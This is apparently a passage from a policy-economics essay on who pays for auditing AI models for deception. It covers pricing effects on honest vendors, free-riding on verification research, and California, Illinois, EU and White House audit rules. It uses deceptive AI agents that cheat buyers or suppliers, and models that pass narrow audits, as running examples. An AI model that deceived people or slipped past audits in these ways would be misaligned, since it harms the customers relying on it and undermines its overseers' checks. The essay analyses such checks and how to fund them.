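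The smaller developer can't pass on its $100, because customers would buy from the larger one. If the larger developer raises its price by one cent to cover its audit, the smaller one can do the same, but that brings in only $1,000 towards its $10 million bill. Its owners have to cover the rest or close the business. If they close it, the larger developer has less competition and may raise its price by more than a cent. The audit rule would then cost customers more than the auditors' fees alone would indicate.

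The best-known estimates of what small firms would pay under the EU's AI Act date from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final text. A study led by the think tank CEPS for the European Commission put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a small firm with a high-risk AI system could face costs of up to €400,000. That is roughly the top of CEPS's range plus one year's maintenance, so it applies to a firm that doesn't already have a quality management system. A €400,000 bill would be 4% of turnover for a firm with a turnover of €10 million, but 0.04% for a firm a hundred times larger.

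Lawmakers can exempt small developers from audit requirements. Illinois requires an outside audit only from frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). At that threshold, a $10 million audit would cost 2% of revenue. But the exemption doesn't remove customers' doubts, so an honest developer with $50 million in revenue may still have to buy an audit to win a contract, or lose the contract to a larger rival that has already been audited. The threshold also gives developers just below it a reason to avoid growing past it.

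Small firms that build on someone else's model can share its audit. The fixed cost of an audit is hardest on small companies that train their own models, and these are the companies that could give customers an alternative to the largest developers.

### What deceptive vendors cost honest ones

Deceptive vendors can cost honest ones money even if they never sell anything. The $10 fee keeps all 50 deceptive vendors out of the market, but the fee and the false rejections still cost the honest vendors and their customers $11,400, or $228 for each deceptive vendor kept out.

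Without a test, honest vendors bear most of the cost of deception through lower prices. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 vendors are deceptive, so buyers offer $90. One honest vendor then turns deceptive and saves $20. One more buyer in a thousand will lose $400 instead of gaining $100, so buyers offer every vendor 50 cents less. The lower price compensates buyers as a group for the added risk, so the 979 vendors that are still honest bear about $490 of the $500 loss that one vendor caused.

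Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that a decision imposes on other people and that the person deciding has no reason to consider. The usual remedy is to charge whoever causes it. A charge of $490 would deter a vendor that gains $20 by deceiving. But nobody can charge a vendor they can't identify, so in practice every vendor pays for tests, including the honest ones.

The price doesn't adjust in this way when the harm falls on outsiders. If each deceptive agent did $500 of harm to suppliers and none to its buyer, the 50 deceptive agents would cost suppliers $25,000. The test would prevent this for $11,400, but honest vendors and their customers would pay for it and get nothing in return. They would prefer not to have the test, even though its total benefit is well above its cost.

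### Why developers underfund shared verification

A firm that pays for better verification methods gets only part of the benefit. A published method is a public good, because any number of firms can use it at once and its inventor can't easily exclude those that didn't pay.

If researchers could redesign the test so that it wrongly failed 5% of honest agents instead of 10%, honest vendors would save an average of $1 each, or $950 altogether. The research would be worth doing if it cost $500, but no vendor would pay for it alone because each would save only about $1.

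Free-riding is less of a problem among a few large developers. Suppose a research project costs $300 million and is worth $200 million to each of three developers. None would pay for it alone, but all three gain if they pay $100 million each. They need an agreement because each would gain even more if the other two paid for everything. Three companies can reach one more easily than 1,000 vendors can. A developer that would gain more than $300 million from the project would pay for it without any agreement.

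Rivals get some of this research for free. For example, by describing its accidental penalty on written reasoning, Google warned every other developer about the same mistake. But much of the most useful work is still missing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

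Test questions can't be a public good, because a developer could train its model on published ones. Firms can instead share the method for writing new questions, the tools for reading a model's activations, and a supply of trained auditors. If one firm pays for these, its competitors will use them too.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they manage risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a system in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Developers pay for the disclosure, and the public pays for the government checks.

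Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a category of state-designated verifiers called independent verification organisations. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the nonprofit Fathom as the bill's source. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

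The enacted text of SB 813, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set out by 1 January 2028 how verifiers can apply, the criteria they must meet and the procedures for removing them. The first verifier could be designated after that date, although the bill is often described as promising certified verifiers by January 2028, for instance in Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

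The law doesn't require any company to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the law's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. A company that hires a verifier pays for it. The verifier may charge "reasonable market rates" but can't accept terms that make its payment depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but it doesn't stop a client that is unhappy with the result from hiring a different verifier the next year.

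Earlier versions of the bill would have let the state charge verifiers and applicants fees to cover its costs. The enacted version has no such clause, so the cost of running the scheme presumably falls on California's taxpayers. A 2025 draft of AB 1405, published by LegiPlex, proposed an "AI Auditors Enrollment Fund" for money the agency collected, so auditors may have to pay to enrol. If they do, they will pass some of that cost on to their clients.

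Two other changes to SB 813 affect who pays for deception. Under the original bill, a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used its model's certificate as a defence. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. In the running example, when vendors don't know what they are selling, 10 deceptive agents pass the test and cost their buyers $4,000. If a certificate blocked every claim, those buyers would bear the whole loss.

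The definition of an audit also became narrower. An earlier version covered whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. The enacted version covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. A developer could therefore pay for and pass an audit that shows very little about whether its model is deceptive. New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools had a similar problem. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law's audits seem to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

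The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813, arguing in part that companies would buy audits defensively because courts could take them into account. This is plausible. If a company might face a $20 million claim and believes an audit lowers its chance of losing by one percentage point, the audit is worth $200,000 to it, even if nobody learns anything about the model. The association would rather have companies assess their own systems, which would be cheaper, but customers would again have to rely on the vendor's claims.

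OpenAI belongs to the association but supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI may simply think they are good laws. A large developer that already admits outside assessors would also lose less from an audit regime than its smaller competitors.

Xinhua also reports that, starting in 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from doing covered audits. This should keep out some bad auditors, but it could also make auditors scarcer and raise their fees, at least until enough register.

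### What other states and the EU require

Illinois has gone further than California. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires developers above the revenue threshold to pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an audit cost $10 million, a developer that cared only about the fine would save money by skipping it. An audit closer in size to METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI, which used about $400,000 in credits, would cost less than the maximum fine. Few large developers would want to break the law so openly, but low fines give them a reason to choose a cheap auditor.

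Virginia has so far only commissioned a study. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. Neither New York's law on frontier models nor SB 53 has an equivalent of the Illinois audit.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the New York and California laws because they generally rely on developers to assess their own models and disclose the results. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to use independent external evaluators for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A developer is excused if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has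 searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

The developer arranges the evaluation and would normally pay for it. The second excuse could matter a lot while good evaluators are scarce, and it gives developers little reason to help train more of them. Stan reports that the EU also appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. If they help officials examine models, the public will bear part of that cost.

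### The White House accord

In the United States, the federal government has relied on a pledge. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord that Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary but allows that laws might follow (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

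The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold the first board review. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

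The pledge specifies who pays the auditor but not how extensive the audit must be. One company could keep its promise with a $100,000 contract and another with a $10 million one. If the public can't tell which company chose the thorough auditor, that company spends $9.9 million more and gets no extra credit. The accord could then create a small lemons market of its own in audits.

Developers that haven't signed, such as Microsoft and Amazon, do not pay for even the cheap version. Signing may also add little cost for some signers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which already give outside evaluators access.

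### Five ways to pay

Most of these laws and pledges make the developer pay. The money could instead come from customers, an industry levy or taxpayers. Alternatively, the law could require nothing in advance and make developers pay for harm afterwards.

| Who pays | Cost of checking | Effect on deceptive vendors | Pressure on whoever does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | One audit per model, which is hard on small developers | The fee deters those that expect to fail | To keep the client happy |
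| Customer | Many customers may pay for the same test | They can try for free | To find the truth, since the customer wants it |
| Levy on all developers | One audit per model, shared by size | They can try for free, unless they pay a deposit | Little from any one developer |
| Taxpayers | One audit per model | The same as with a levy | To keep the government happy |
| Developer, after harm | None beforehand, but lawsuits are expensive | Deters them if harm usually comes to light | None, but the developer gains by hiding evidence |

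The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, supports independent auditors like those in financial accounting, where the audited company pays. It argues that accountants stake their reputations on their work, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. The main objection is that the client can reward a lenient auditor. The example is also less reassuring for AI, because Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron's fraud was discovered. An auditor that approved a deceptive AI model might keep its reputation for as long as the deception went undetected.

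Hardly anyone proposes that customers should pay for all verification, but Mittal suggests that a customer that trusts no auditor can run its own tests. Such a customer has good reason to want an accurate result. But if 100 customers each pay $10 to test the same agent, they spend $1,000 on information that one of them could have bought for $10 and shared. Customers who realise this have a reason to wait for someone else to test the agent first.

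Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluators itself. A levy based on use would also help small developers. Suppose one developer handles a billion tasks, another handles 100,000, and each needs a $10 million audit. A levy of about two cents per task would pay for both audits. The small developer would owe $2,000 instead of $10 million, and the large one would owe nearly $20 million.

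Under a levy, the large developer could fairly object that it is subsidising a competitor. A levy can also waste money. If the small developer's model creates only $1 million of value, a $10 million audit is wasteful, but the developer will still ask for one if it pays only $2,000. A levy therefore needs a rule about which models should get a full audit, and cheaper tests for the rest.

Public funding makes most sense where the public would suffer the harm, as when a payment agent cheats suppliers. It can also pay for research that no developer would fund alone. But a government may have its own reasons to want a favourable result. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. Even without falsifying a test, a government that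 wants its country's developers to beat foreign competitors could delay an unwelcome report or cut the budget of the people writing it. Taxpayers might also object to paying for tests that make a private company's product easier to sell.

Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, says in Rugaber and colleagues' article that the American people now bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions. Pascal calls first for robust legal liability, and also for regulation and an end to the race between developers. Liability can cost honest vendors very little. At a price of $100, a deceptive payment-agent vendor earns $40 per contract. If it had to repay the buyer's $400 loss whenever someone proved the deception, it would leave the market once the chance of proof exceeded 10%. Honest vendors could then keep all of the $20 they earn per contract without paying for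 a test, compared with $8 under the test fee.

Liability faces the same objections as bonds, since nobody may ever prove a well-hidden deception and the vendor may be unable to pay. If the chance of proof is 2%, the vendor expects to repay $8 and still earns $32, while buyers or suppliers bear nearly all the harm. Liability therefore works best on large developers whose failures leave evidence. The law can create that evidence by requiring developers to keep records that an auditor or a court can later examine.
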